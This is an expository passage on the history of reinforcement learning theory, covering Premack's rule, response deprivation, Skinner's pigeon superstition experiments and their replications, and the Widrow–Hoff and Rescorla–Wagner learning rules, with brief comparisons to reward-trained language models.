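Meehl could have accommodated these rats, since he always tied a reinforcer to a schedule of deprivation. His account has more trouble when the same animal, in the same state, does three activities at different rates. Suppose a monkey does A most, C least, and B somewhere in between. By Premack's rule, B should reinforce C but not A, so B is not trans-situational. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, report that Premack later found cases like this in monkeys, where access to a device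 reinforced some responses and not others. The Weak Law had become testable, and it turned out to be false as a strict generalisation. Meehl had expected exceptions and was willing to accept them, as long as psychologists could work out what they had in common.

Premack's rule has its own difficulty with units. Lever presses are easy to compare with door pushes, but it isn't clear how many chocolates equal one turn at pinball, or whether a rat's mouthful counts as one response or several. Premack later compared activities by the time an animal spends on them. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan reply that something as brief as a lever press is awkward to time, and that time may not be the right common measure.

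### Response deprivation

Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, tested Premack's rule and found that a more probable activity reinforced a less probable one only when the arrangement kept the more probable one below the level subjects would freely choose. Premack had noticed something similar by 1965. Rats that already got as much of the more probable activity as they would freely choose had no reason to do more of the less probable one.

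William Timberlake and James Allison made this the whole explanation in 1974. In their theory, which they called *response deprivation*, it doesn't matter which activity is more probable. An activity becomes a reinforcer when the animal, by doing its usual amount of the required activity, would get less than its usual amount of the other. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan give the condition as

*I / C > Oᵢ / O꜀*

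Here *I* is how much of the required activity the animal must do to earn an amount *C* of the other activity. *Oᵢ* and *O꜀* are how much it does of each when both are freely available.

For example, suppose that a girl with a free hour spends 40 minutes colouring and 10 minutes on arithmetic. Colouring is much the more probable activity, so by Premack's rule the chance to do arithmetic can't reinforce it. The free ratio of colouring to arithmetic is 40/10, or 4. A teacher now makes arithmetic depend on colouring, in one of three ways:

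| Colouring required for each minute of arithmetic | Arithmetic earned by the usual 40 minutes of colouring | Expected effect on colouring |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 5 minutes, half the usual amount | more colouring |
| 4 minutes | 10 minutes, the usual amount | none |
| 2 minutes | 20 minutes, twice the usual amount | less colouring, if she has to do all the arithmetic she earns |

Under the first arrangement, she would have to colour for 80 minutes to earn her usual 10 minutes of arithmetic, but she has only an hour. She might settle for 48 minutes of colouring and 6 of arithmetic. That is still more colouring than she did when she was free to choose, so arithmetic has reinforced colouring. The third arrangement turns the same arithmetic into a punisher for the same girl.

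Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan describe a 1980 experiment with schoolchildren who coloured much more than they did arithmetic. When the schedule kept arithmetic below its free level, the children coloured even more to get it. In a 1979 experiment with rats, running reinforced eating or eating reinforced running, depending only on the terms of the schedule. The experimenters didn't have to make the rats any hungrier. In a master's thesis, Marmaroff (1972) had already reported that six rats ran more to get a drink whether or not drinking had been the more probable activity beforehand.

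The same condition explains why Premack's rule worked as well as it did. He usually required one unit of one activity for each unit of the other. One monkey usually pressed a lever 50 times and pushed a door 100 times. When it had to press the lever to unlock the door, 50 presses would have allowed only 50 pushes, so it had to press more to reach its usual 100. With the devices the other way round, its usual 100 pushes would unlock the lever more than the 50 times it needed. Since the monkey was not deprived of either activity, the theory of response deprivation correctly implies that it would not push more.

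Timberlake is reviewing his own theory and, unsurprisingly, ranks it best. The review concedes that a measurement of free behaviour holds only for the circumstances in which it was taken. A child who enjoys arithmetic one day may be tired of it a few days later. It is also unclear how closely the theory relates to Thorndike's law. Thorndike claimed that reward leaves a lasting connection, whereas Timberlake and Allison's condition concerns how an animal divides its time while a schedule is in force. In Premack's experiment, some effect did briefly outlast the schedule. After he removed the door, his monkey pressed the lever 78 times in the first session and 56 in the second, then fell below its original 50.

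The law of effect is therefore not circular if we identify the reinforcer before the learning that the law is supposed to explain. But no list of reinforcers can identify them in advance, because the same pellet may strengthen pressing, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on how hungry the rat is, what else it could be doing and how much pressing the schedule requires for each pellet. A numerical reward might well pass Meehl's test of strengthening many different responses, but it is much less clear what would count as its free level.

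## 1937–1985: Skinner's three-term contingency and the superstition experiments

Under Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction must closely follow an act to strengthen it, but the act need not have caused the satisfaction. A cat that happened to scratch its ear just before somebody let it out of a box should become more likely to scratch its ear there. B.F. Skinner accepted this consequence, and in 1948 he reported an experiment with pigeons that seemed to prove it. If he was right, an animal can learn an act that has no effect, and conditioning depends only on when the reward arrives.

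### Emitted and elicited behaviour

Skinner (1937) set out his terms in a reply to two Polish physiologists, Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, who had given a dog a shock that made it lift its leg, and then fed it. Eventually the dog lifted its leg without the shock. Skinner argued that this experiment mixed two kinds of behaviour. A *respondent* is a response that a particular stimulus elicits, as the shock made the dog lift its leg. An *operant* is a response that the animal emits without such a stimulus. Skinner allowed that some stimulus might elicit the same movement on another occasion, but he knew of none that makes a rat press a lever, so an experimenter has to wait for the rat to press.

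Konorski and Miller also claimed that they could place a dog's paw on a lever, feed the dog, and eventually see it make the movement by itself. Thorndike's animals had never learned from having their limbs moved for them. Skinner suggested that the dog finds it unpleasant to have its leg bent, so relief reinforces any movement of its own that eases the tension. If so, the dog was still learning from its own acts. This explanation is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it.

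Skinner measured the strength of lever pressing by its rate. Physiologists could measure a reflex by how soon it followed a stimulus and how its size varied with the strength of the stimulus, but no stimulus elicited the lever presses. In the experiments behind *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), each press moved a pen up one step on moving paper, so a steep line meant fast responding and a flat line meant none.

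A rat may press a lever with its left paw, its right paw or its nose, and no two presses are exactly alike. Skinner treated them all as one operant because they all move the lever. But in a 1935 paper, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Cumulative Record*, chapter 34, he wrote that a property defines a class only once experiments have shown that the class is real. For example, if rewarding presses with pellets makes all these kinds more frequent together, that is a reason to treat them as one class.

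### The three-term contingency

A *contingency* is an if-then arrangement, such as a pellet for pressing while the lamp is on. Skinner's *three-term contingency* consists of the stimulus, the response and the reinforcer, and he added that it implies at least one more variable, such as how long the rat has gone without food. (In the comparison with language models, the prompt takes the lamp's place.)

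To train a discrimination, an experimenter first gives a hungry rat a pellet for each lever press while a lamp is on. The rat presses more, and because of stimulus generalisation it also presses more when the lamp is off. The experimenter then alternates the two conditions and gives pellets only when the lamp is on. The rat gradually stops pressing in the dark but continues in the light. Skinner called the result a *pseudo-reflex* because it looks like a reflex in which light causes pressing, but depends on the pellets the rat has received for pressing.

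Skinner and C.B. Ferster later alternated schedules of reinforcement, each with its own signal. In a foreword to Skinner's book, W.H. Morse describes how the same animal switched between very different patterns of responding as the signals changed. General hunger can't explain this, because an animal's hunger doesn't change whenever a light changes colour.

Two animals can respond differently to the same contingency, and the contingency alone can't explain the difference. Skinner therefore went much too far in concluding that contingencies are enough to explain attending, remembering and learning, and that psychologists needn't appeal to anything inside the animal.

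### Shaping, chaining, schedules and extinction

An experimenter can't reinforce a response that never occurs. In *shaping*, the experimenter first reinforces something that does occur and then raises the standard. With a rat that never touched the lever, Skinner reinforced approaching it, then lifting the nose towards it, then raising the front of the body, then touching the lever, and finally pressing it. He could also shape the force of a press. Untrained rats seldom press with more than the equivalent of 20 grams, but he reported that they could learn to press with 100.

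*Chaining* links several responses together using *conditioned reinforcers*, Skinner's counterpart to Hull's secondary reinforcers. For example, if pulling a cord turns on a lamp, and pressing a lever while the lamp is on produces a pellet, the lamp reinforces the pull and also signals that a press will produce food. How well a signal does this seems to depend on how soon food follows it. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes pigeons choosing between two sequences of signals, each lasting 20 seconds and ending in food. They preferred a 15-second signal followed by a 5-second one to the reverse order by about two to one, and they pecked most at the short signal just before food.

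Skinner also found that he didn't have to reinforce every response. On a *fixed-interval schedule*, only the first response after a set time produces food. Pigeons on such a schedule typically pause after eating and then respond until the next food arrives. On a *variable-interval schedule*, the required time changes from one feeding to the next, so the bird can't tell exactly when a response will produce food.

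After intermittent reinforcement, extinction can take a long time. One of Skinner's pigeons had been getting food once a minute regardless of what it did, and it hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times after he turned the food off.

### Superstition in the pigeon

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described an experiment in which he kept pigeons at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

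Six of the eight birds developed a response so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. The sixth made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the regular feedings began.

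Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental pairing. Suppose a bird is turning left when the hopper appears. The food strengthens turning left, so the bird turns more often during the next 15 seconds and is more likely to be turning when the hopper comes back, which strengthens the turning further. Sometimes the food will arrive while the bird is doing something else, and many turns will go unrewarded, but Skinner thought the bird would still form a strong habit. Short intervals should work best, because a long wait leaves more time for unrewarded responses to extinguish. He did find one minute much less effective than 15 seconds, though a bird that already had a ritual could keep it up with longer waits.

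Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck. He also considered the bird that hopped important evidence. He extinguished its hopping twice. Feeding it at regular intervals brought the hopping back after the first extinction but produced walking about the cage after the second, as one would expect if chance determines the response.

Skinner's report doesn't establish what each bird was doing when the first few feedings arrived, and his whole explanation depends on that. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, adds that Skinner did not report the number of sessions or how closely each ritual preceded food. The main evidence that the rituals arose by chance is therefore that different birds did different things. Even if they did, that would not show that accidental pairings caused the differences.

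### What the birds did just before food

Staddon and Simmelhag kept much better records in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971). Simmelhag watched the pigeons and pressed buttons to log when each of sixteen kinds of behaviour occurred. Four birds received two seconds of grain every 12 seconds regardless of what they did. In another phase, the same birds received it at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds.

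When food came every 12 seconds, all four birds eventually spent the last part of the interval pecking at the wall that held the food opening. Staddon and Simmelhag called this the *terminal response*. Earlier in the interval, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or moved along the wall. These *interim activities* varied more from bird to bird, though each bird performed its own in a rigid order. They rarely occurred just before food arrived, so accidental pairing with food is a poor explanation for them. Skinner may sometimes have been watching interim activities, which could be more noticeable than the pecking.

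The behavior of one pigeon, Bird 49, is especially hard to explain with Skinner's theory. For its first seven sessions, the bird nearly always had its head in the food opening when the grain arrived. Accidental pairing should have strengthened this response more than any other. But in the eighth session the bird abruptly switched to pecking the wall, which it hadn't done in earlier sessions, and it kept pecking.

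Staddon and Simmelhag noted that food itself makes pigeons peck. The time since the last feeding may have become a Pavlovian signal for food and begun to elicit the same response, a process called *stimulus substitution*. They thought this explanation was incomplete. On the variable schedule, one bird's terminal response was putting its head in the opening instead of pecking, and stimulus substitution doesn't explain why the others aimed their pecks at the wall. Skinner had said little about where candidate responses come from. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed a broader account modelled on natural selection, in which an animal's species, past and surroundings supply the candidates and reinforcement eliminates some of them.

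Interim activities seemed related to a puzzle that the psychologist John Falk had found. Rats fed at intervals will drink enormous amounts of water if it is available. *Making Animals Alcoholic* recounts that Falk rejected accidental reinforcement as the explanation because his animals drank just after the food arrived, not just before.

Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a key, for two of these birds and two new ones. The general pattern of behaviour hardly changed. They suggested that in experiments like this, the requirement to peck the key may mostly determine where a pigeon pecks, not whether or how often. If so, key pecking for food is a less pure example of operant conditioning than it appears to be.

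Their design shows that accidental pairing didn't select Bird 49's pecking, but it can't show that pairing played no part afterwards. Once a bird pecks until the food arrives, food follows pecking every time. Testing whether this matters requires changing which behavior the food follows.

### Chance pairing against species-typical behaviour

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, did this in nine experiments, mostly with four pigeons in each. They used a large chamber so that a nearby wall would not force a bird to face the food. In the first experiment, food came every 15 seconds and the birds behaved much alike. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the hopper wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched at it. This wall-directed behaviour appeared within the first two sessions,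 but none of the birds pecked the wall.

Four further experiments tested whether the relation between behaviour and food was responsible:

| What the experimenters did | What should happen if pairing with food is the main cause | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then gave food regardless | The trained act persists, since food will often follow it | The trained acts declined rapidly, and wall-directed behaviour replaced them |
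| Stopped food for 12 sessions, then gave it regardless again | Chance may pick a new ritual, as with Skinner's hopping bird | The same wall-directed behaviour returned |
| Gave food for staying near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour increases markedly | It showed no consistent increase |
| Cancelled food if the bird was near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour fails to develop | All four birds developed it at first, and one kept it up |

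The first of these experiments is the most direct test of Skinner's feedback loop, because each bird had already learned an act that the loop could strengthen. The observer wasn't told which bird had learned which act. The last experiment shows that a consequence can fail to prevent a response, much as pigeons will peck a lit key even when pecking cancels their food. But wall-directed behaviour did decline with training in three of the four birds, which mostly circled or stood off to one side instead. Timberlake and Lucas point out that these replacements weren't arbitrary, since other birds had done the same things when food came regardless of their behaviour.

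Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food elicits parts of a pigeon's natural *appetitive behaviour*, what it does when looking for food. On this view, the pendulum swings and turns that Skinner treated as separate rituals are pieces of a common pattern. To test the idea, they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then circled it with their heads down, like pigeons foraging on the ground, which fits the theory. But a third spent most of its time bobbing at a side wall, the fourth did some of both, and the researchers couldn't say what wall-directed behaviour is for in the wild.

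The two replications also had different results on pecking. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that other strains of pigeon peck more, but Staddon and Simmelhag's four birds were White Carneaux, the strain that Timberlake and Lucas mostly used. Longer training may explain part of the difference, since two of four birds eventually pecked during a run of 50 sessions, but it can't explain all of it, because one of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds pecked in its first session. The difference is a serious problem for simple stimulus substitution, which predicts pecking. It gives little support to accidental pairing, since both studies found more similarity between birds than Skinner's account would suggest.

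Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, describe a comparison between species that supports the same conclusion. When food arrived regardless of what the birds did, ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, but chickens did almost nothing except scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

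### What is left of accidental reinforcement

Skinner stood by his explanation. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from chapter 11 of *Upon Further Reflection*, he calls accidental reinforcement some of the best evidence for the power of operant conditioning, and suggests that this may be why Staddon and Simmelhag challenged it. His suggestion concerns their motives and doesn't explain Bird 49's behavior.

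Skinner had a better argument, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from Chapter 6 of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*. An animal that can learn from a single reinforcement is bound to be vulnerable to coincidence, because it can't tell from one occasion whether its act produced the food. This seems right, but it doesn't imply that the mistake will last. After a hundred feedings, the animal has had many chances to find that food also comes when it does something else.

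Experimenters have tested whether accidental pairing has lasting effects by training pigeons to peck a key for food, then delivering the food at similar intervals whether or not they pecked. If it does, the birds should keep pecking. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pecking often fell instead, sometimes almost to zero. It did persist in some experiments, but several of these used coloured lights, which could have elicited pecking by signalling food. The evidence from people isn't much stronger. In one experiment, 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived regardless of what they did, and only three students developed consistent superstitions.

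*Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the APS Observer, objects more generally that closeness in time isn't enough for learning. If an experimenter keeps rewarding a response but adds enough free rewards that the response no longer makes reward more likely, animals stop responding reliably, even though reward follows the response as often as before. A defender of Skinner could reply that the free rewards strengthen other acts, which then compete with the original one. But the free rewards would have to build up those acts by accident, an effect the pigeon experiments failed to find.

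Accidental pairing may still strengthen an act for a while, or alter the details of one that the animal was going to perform anyway. Timberlake and Lucas accept that they can't rule out a role for it in maintaining behaviour. But there is little evidence that it turns arbitrary acts into lasting rituals, so superstition fits awkwardly on a list of regularities that language models should share with animals. If training strengthens whatever a model happened to do before a reward, and the useless habit lasts, the model will match Skinner's description of pigeons but probably not their actual behaviour.

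## 1960–1981: Learning from error in the delta rule and the Rescorla–Wagner model

Skinner thought that food strengthens whatever an animal did just before the food arrived. Many psychologists took a similar view of Pavlovian conditioning, in which a tone that comes just before a shock should frighten an animal more with every pairing. Experiments in the 1960s showed that pairing isn't enough for learning, and two psychologists explained the results with a rule in which animals learn only when their predictions are wrong. Two engineers at Stanford had already built a machine that used almost the same rule to sort patterns.

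### A machine that is given the answer

Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, describe Adaline, a pattern classifier about the size of a lunch pail. An operator enters a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches. The switches allow 65,536 patterns, a lot to list by hand, so Widrow and Hoff wanted a machine that could learn the categories from a few examples.

Each switch sends a signal of +1 or −1. The machine multiplies each signal by an adjustable weight, adds the results and a constant (a seventeenth weight), and shows the total on a meter. The operator sets another switch to the correct output for the pattern, and the meter can then show the error. The operator changes every weight by one-seventeenth of the error, in whichever direction reduces it.

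In one demonstration, the meter was supposed to read +60 for a T, 0 for a G and −60 for an F. Suppose the meter reads 26 for a T. The error is 34, so the operator changes each of the 17 weights by 2, upwards if its signal is +1 and downwards if it is −1. Each change adds 2 to the total, which brings the reading to 60. The changes usually disturb the readings for the other letters a little, so the operator has to go through the patterns repeatedly until the errors are small.

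The rule follows from a little calculus. Let *d* be the desired output, *x* the list of signals and *w* the list of weights. The machine's output is *w·x*, which means each weight times its signal, all added up. The error is

*e = d − w·x*

The machine should make *e*² small, since squaring counts errors in both directions. If the weight *wⱼ* rises slightly, *e*² changes at the rate −2*exⱼ*. To go downhill, we change the weight in the opposite direction, by a small multiple of *exⱼ*. Absorbing the 2 into the learning rate *η* gives

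*Δw = η(d − w·x)x*

This is the *Widrow–Hoff rule*, also called the *delta rule*. For Adaline, *η* was 1/17. Widrow and Hoff point out that nobody has to do calculus while the machine learns, because the error and the signals give the direction of each change.

They also tested how few examples the machine needs. They made 100 noisy versions of the letters X, T, C and J on a three-by-three grid, to be sorted into two categories. After slow training on all 100, the best weights they could find misclassified 12. After training on only ten patterns picked at random, the machine misclassified 25 of the 100, and three repetitions gave 19, 20 and 28 errors.

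During training, Adaline always receives the correct output *d*, whatever output it produced. In this respect it is like a language model in pretraining and unlike the people in Thorndike's word experiments, who heard only "right" or "wrong".

### Shocks with and without a tone

Robert Rescorla, a psychologist at Yale, tested whether pairing a tone with a shock is enough to produce Pavlovian conditioning. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (Rescorla, 1968), the tone was the conditioned stimulus, or CS. He trained 24 rats to press a bar for food, then removed the bars and gave the rats five daily sessions of tones and shocks. Each session had twelve two-minute tones.

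One group got twelve shocks a session at random times, regardless of the tone. A second group had the same schedule, except that Rescorla cancelled every shock due while the tone was off, leaving about 2.4 a session. On average, these two groups got the same number of shocks during the tone. A third group got about 2.4 shocks a session at random times.

Rescorla then put the bars back and sounded the tone while the rats were pressing for food. Frightened rats press less, so he measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the tone by the total during the tone and an equal period before it. This *suppression ratio* is 0.5 if the tone makes no difference and 0 if the rat stops pressing. The tone sharply reduced pressing in the second group but had little effect on the first, although both had been shocked equally often while it was on.

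A second experiment, with 80 rats in ten groups, varied the chance of a shock in each two-minute period, both with and without the tone. Rats with a 40 per cent chance either way showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10 per cent chance during the tone and none otherwise were considerably more afraid of it, although over 60 tones they would have had about 6 shocks during the tone, compared with about 24 for the 40 per cent group.

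Conditioning therefore depended on how much more likely a shock was with the tone than without it. Rescorla called this relation *contingency*. Skinner used the same word for consequences that depend on a response, but in Rescorla's experiments the shocks came regardless of what the rats did.

Rescorla suggested that shocks during the tone build up fear of it, while shocks at other times build up an opposing inhibition. He admitted that it was "perhaps fortuitous" that the two should cancel when a shock was equally likely with or without the tone. His account described the data reasonably well but didn't explain this balance.

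### Kamin's blocking experiments

Leon Kamin's *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, written for a 1967 symposium and published in 1969, showed that an animal can learn almost nothing from a signal even when a shock follows it every time. His rats pressed a bar for food. Four times a day, a light, a noise or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. He then tested the rats with the light alone. The table gives the median suppression ratio for each group on the first test.

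| Training, in order | Ratio during the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials with light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 8 trials with both, then 16 with noise alone | 0.25 |
| 16 trials with noise alone, then 8 with both | 0.45 |
| 24 trials with noise alone | 0.44 |

Eight trials with both signals were normally enough to make rats very afraid of the light. But the rats that had already learned about the noise were no more afraid of the light than rats that had never had it paired with a shock. The noise had *blocked* learning about the light. The second and third groups had exactly the same trials in a different order, so the number of pairings can't explain the difference. (Kamin's control groups suggested that the second group's ratio of 0.25 reflected the four days between its last trial with the light and the test.)

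Kamin originally suspected that the rats were too busy attending to the noise to notice the light. He abandoned this idea after looking at 153 rats on the first trial with both signals. Their median ratio had been 0.02 during the noise alone and rose to 0.15 when the light was added. This rise came before the shock on that trial, so the rats must have noticed the light. They could also learn about it quickly if it was informative. After a single trial in which no shock followed the noise and light together, rats were much less afraid of the combination.

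He then made the shock itself unexpected. Some rats learned about the noise with a shock of 1 milliampere, but got 4 milliamperes once the light was added. Their ratio during the light alone was 0.14, so blocking had mostly disappeared. The stronger shock alone does not explain this, because rats that got 4 milliamperes throughout had a ratio of 0.36, which was not reliably different from that of the rats showing ordinary blocking.

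Kamin concluded that a shock produces learning only if it surprises the animal. A rat that has heard the noise expects the usual shock, so the shock gives it no reason to learn about the light.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned the idea of surprise into an equation. On each trial, the strength *V* of every signal present changes by

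*ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)*

*V* is the signal's *associative strength*, roughly how strongly it makes the animal expect the outcome. *α* depends on how noticeable the signal is, and *β* depends on the outcome, such as a particular shock. Together they set the learning rate. *λ* is the greatest total strength the outcome can support, and is zero on a trial without the outcome. *ΣV* is the combined strength of all the signals present. The strengths of absent signals don't change.

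The difference *λ − ΣV* is the prediction error. Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's earlier learning model also moved a quantity part of the way towards a limit on each trial, but in the Rescorla–Wagner model, signals that appear together share one error.

Suppose that *αβ* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1, and a light comes before each shock:

| Trial | Strength before | Error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
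| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

The light's strength increases by less on each trial because less of the shock is unexpected, and it gradually approaches 1. If a tone is then presented with the light, their total strength is 1 + 0, so the error is zero and the tone's strength stays at 0. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found, with the light in place of his noise.

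If the light and tone are both new, each gains 0.20 on the first trial. The total is then 0.40, so the error is 0.60 and each gains another 0.12. They stop changing when their total reaches 1, at about 0.5 each. If we add the tone after only three trials with the light, the remaining error of 0.512 is split between them, so the tone ends at 0.256. Kamin found partial blocking when he stopped the initial training early. The rule also fits his experiment with the stronger shock, since a larger *λ* creates a new error that lets the added signal gain strength.

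When two new signals are trained together, the one that is easier to notice can gain more strength, an effect Pavlov called *overshadowing*. Kamin trained rats with a light and a faint noise together, then tested each alone and got suppression ratios of 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. If the noise's *α* is a quarter of the light's, the rule gives the light a final strength of 0.8 and the noise 0.2.

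The rule can also explain, without relying on a coincidence, why Rescorla found no fear of the tone when shocks were equally likely with and without it. The explanation works if we count the experimental chamber as a signal that is always present. Shocks without the tone make the chamber frightening. Suppose that the chance of a shock is *p* with the tone and *q* without it, and that learning rates are the same on trials with and without shocks. After long training, the chamber has an average strength of *q*, and the chamber and tone together have an average strength of *p*, which leaves the tone with *p − q*. The tone therefore has no strength if both chances are 40 per cent, but has some if *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is zero.

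Another of Kamin's results supports the idea that a signal's strength doesn't change when the signal is absent. He prevented blocking when he extinguished the rats' fear of the noise before adding the light. When he extinguished it after training them with both, the rats still didn't fear the light. Under the rule, the light didn't gain strength during that training because the noise already predicted the shock, and nothing that later happens to the noise alone can change the light's strength.

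### The same rule from two problems

To compare the two rules, let *x* be 1 for a signal that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Let each signal's weight *w* be its strength *V*, and let *d* be *λ*. The output *w·x* is then just the combined strength of the signals present. If all signals have the same learning rate, *η* takes the place of *αβ*, and the two rules become

*Widrow–Hoff: Δw = η(d − w·x)x*

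*Rescorla–Wagner: ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)x*

When a signal is absent, the final *x* is 0, so the signal's weight doesn't change. Adaline coded a switch in the off position as −1, so that switch's weight changed too. Adaline's learning rule is the same as the Rescorla–Wagner equation once the inputs are coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent.

In *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, a report for the US Air Force, Barto and Sutton (1981) matched the delta rule to the Rescorla–Wagner model term by term and noted that few people had realised the two corresponded. Sutton and Barto (1981) presented the same work to psychologists in *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks*. Neither rule was derived from the other. Widrow and Hoff wanted to minimise errors in sorting patterns, and their theory had nothing to do with blocking, while Rescorla and Wagner wanted a compact description of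 animal experiments.

Barto and Sutton thought this might be very significant for understanding how animals learn associations. The engineering at least explains why such a rule would be useful. With small enough steps, it finds the weights that minimize the average squared error, so it can pick out signals that predict something the others don't.

In one of their simulations, one signal came before every shock, and a second came before only three-quarters of them. The second signal started at full strength and the first at zero. When a shock followed the first signal alone, the shock was unexpected, so the first signal gained strength. When both signals appeared, their combined prediction was too high, so both lost strength. Eventually the first signal, which was more reliable, had all the strength. In blocking, by contrast, the two signals are equally reliable once they appear together,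 so the established one loses no strength.

But the match doesn't show that rats contain anything like Adaline. Many mechanisms could produce changes that fit the same equation, and both Adaline and the rat must predict something from several overlapping signals. Dawson (2008) also argues that the *perceptron*, a simple neural network closely related to Adaline, is formally equivalent to the Rescorla–Wagner model but can predict different results for some conditioning experiments, because the algorithms differ in detail.

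The terms also need some interpretation to meet the equation test's requirement that they stand for the same sort of quantity. For the rat, *λ* depends on a shock that occurred, whereas *d* is the output that an operator wants. We can narrow this difference by treating Adaline's output as a prediction of how the operator will set the switch. Widrow and Hoff themselves describe prediction as a kind of classification.

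### What the rule gets wrong

*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes the model's use in research on subjects as varied as verbal learning, social psychology and colour aftereffects. The model is unusually successful, but it is wrong in several well-known ways.

Extinction is one of them. When the shocks stop, *λ* becomes zero and the light's strength falls by a fifth on each trial, from 0.488 to 0.39, then 0.31, and eventually to almost nothing. In the model, the light is then no different from one that was never paired with a shock. But if experimenters wait a while after extinction and present the signal again, some of the old response comes back, an effect called *spontaneous recovery*. This suggests that extinction leaves at least part of the original learning intact, but the model has only one number for each signal and no way to change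 it between trials.

The model also does not predict *latent inhibition*, in which animals are slower to learn that a tone predicts a shock if they have already heard the tone many times with nothing following it. In the model, a new tone has a strength of zero, and *λ* is also zero when nothing follows the tone. There is no error, so hearing the tone alone should not affect how easily the animal later learns about it.

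Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that learning can fail because the signal, rather than the shock, has lost its effectiveness. This could explain latent inhibition, since an animal that keeps hearing a tone with no consequences may stop processing it fully. It could explain blocking in a similar way, because the added signal comes with a shock that the animal already expects.

Kamin's results don't clearly distinguish between these accounts. He found that rats learned a little about the light on the first trial when it was added to the noise, but no more on the next seven. This fits the idea that the light loses its effectiveness once the rat learns that it adds nothing. But Kamin's own explanation was that the light had slightly weakened the rats' expectation of the shock on the first trial, so the shock was still a bit surprising. Later experimenters found blocking after a single trial with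 both signals, which fits the Rescorla–Wagner rule better.

The model also fails for signals that predict the *absence* of a shock. If a tone frightens a rat but is never followed by a shock when a light accompanies it, the light acquires negative strength in the model. Suppose this strength is −1, and we then present the light alone, without shocks. The error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the light's strength should gradually return to zero. Barto and Sutton report that experimenters, including Rescorla, had repeatedly failed to find this. They also note that animals usually learn slowly at first and then speed up, whereas in the model a single signal gains the most strength on the first trial.

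The model treats each trial as a single step, so it can't explain effects of timing within a trial unless it is extended to shorter steps. Rescorla had already found that his rats were most afraid when the tone began and less afraid as it continued, although the chance of a shock was constant throughout. He suggested that this might be an artefact, because the longer a rat went without pressing, the more likely its next press was to produce food.

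These failures matter for the equation test, which needs a rule that is true of animals. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is best seen as a good approximation to part of Pavlovian learning. A network that followed it exactly would show blocking, as rats do, but it would not show spontaneous recovery or latent inhibition unless other mechanisms were added.

### A theory without actions

The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no term for an action. In these experiments, the experimenters used the rats' bar pressing only to measure fear. Kamin delivered shocks regardless of what the rats were doing, and Rescorla removed the bars while the rats learned about the tone.

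The rule doesn't specify what an animal will do with its prediction. In the example with two new signals, the light ended with half of the available strength, but Kamin's rats almost stopped pressing when they saw a light trained in this way. Predicting their behaviour requires a further assumption about how much strength it takes to stop a rat from pressing. The rule also doesn't make the animal seek or avoid anything, because *λ* measures how much there is to predict, which can be just as large for a shock as for food.

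Barto and Sutton argue that it is a mistake to treat such a rule as a theory of operant conditioning, in which, for example, a rat presses a lever and then gets a pellet. A perceptron also responds and then gets feedback that seems to depend on its response. But its error is always the correct response minus the actual one, so we can give it the correct response and let it calculate the error itself. The feedback we provide then no longer depends on the perceptron's behaviour, and this works in any environment.

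The rat has no such general shortcut, because what a press produces depends on how the experimenter has set up the box. A language model trained by reward is in a similar position. If it answers "112" to "What is 17 times 6?" and the grader returns 0, the grade doesn't show that the answer should have been "102". The Widrow–Hoff rule subtracts the output from the correct answer, which a grade alone doesn't provide.

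## 1968–1997: Temporal-difference learning, and prediction versus control

Because the Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single step, it can't explain *second-order conditioning*, a classic result of Pavlovian conditioning. Suppose a dog has learned to expect food after a light. The experimenter now sounds a tone before the light and leaves out the food. After a few such trials, the dog salivates at the tone as well, although food has never followed it.

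The rule makes the wrong prediction here. The light has a strength of 1 and the tone has 0, and *λ* is 0 because there is no food, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1. Both signals lose strength, which takes the tone below zero. According to the rule, then, the dog should treat the tone as a sign that food won't come.

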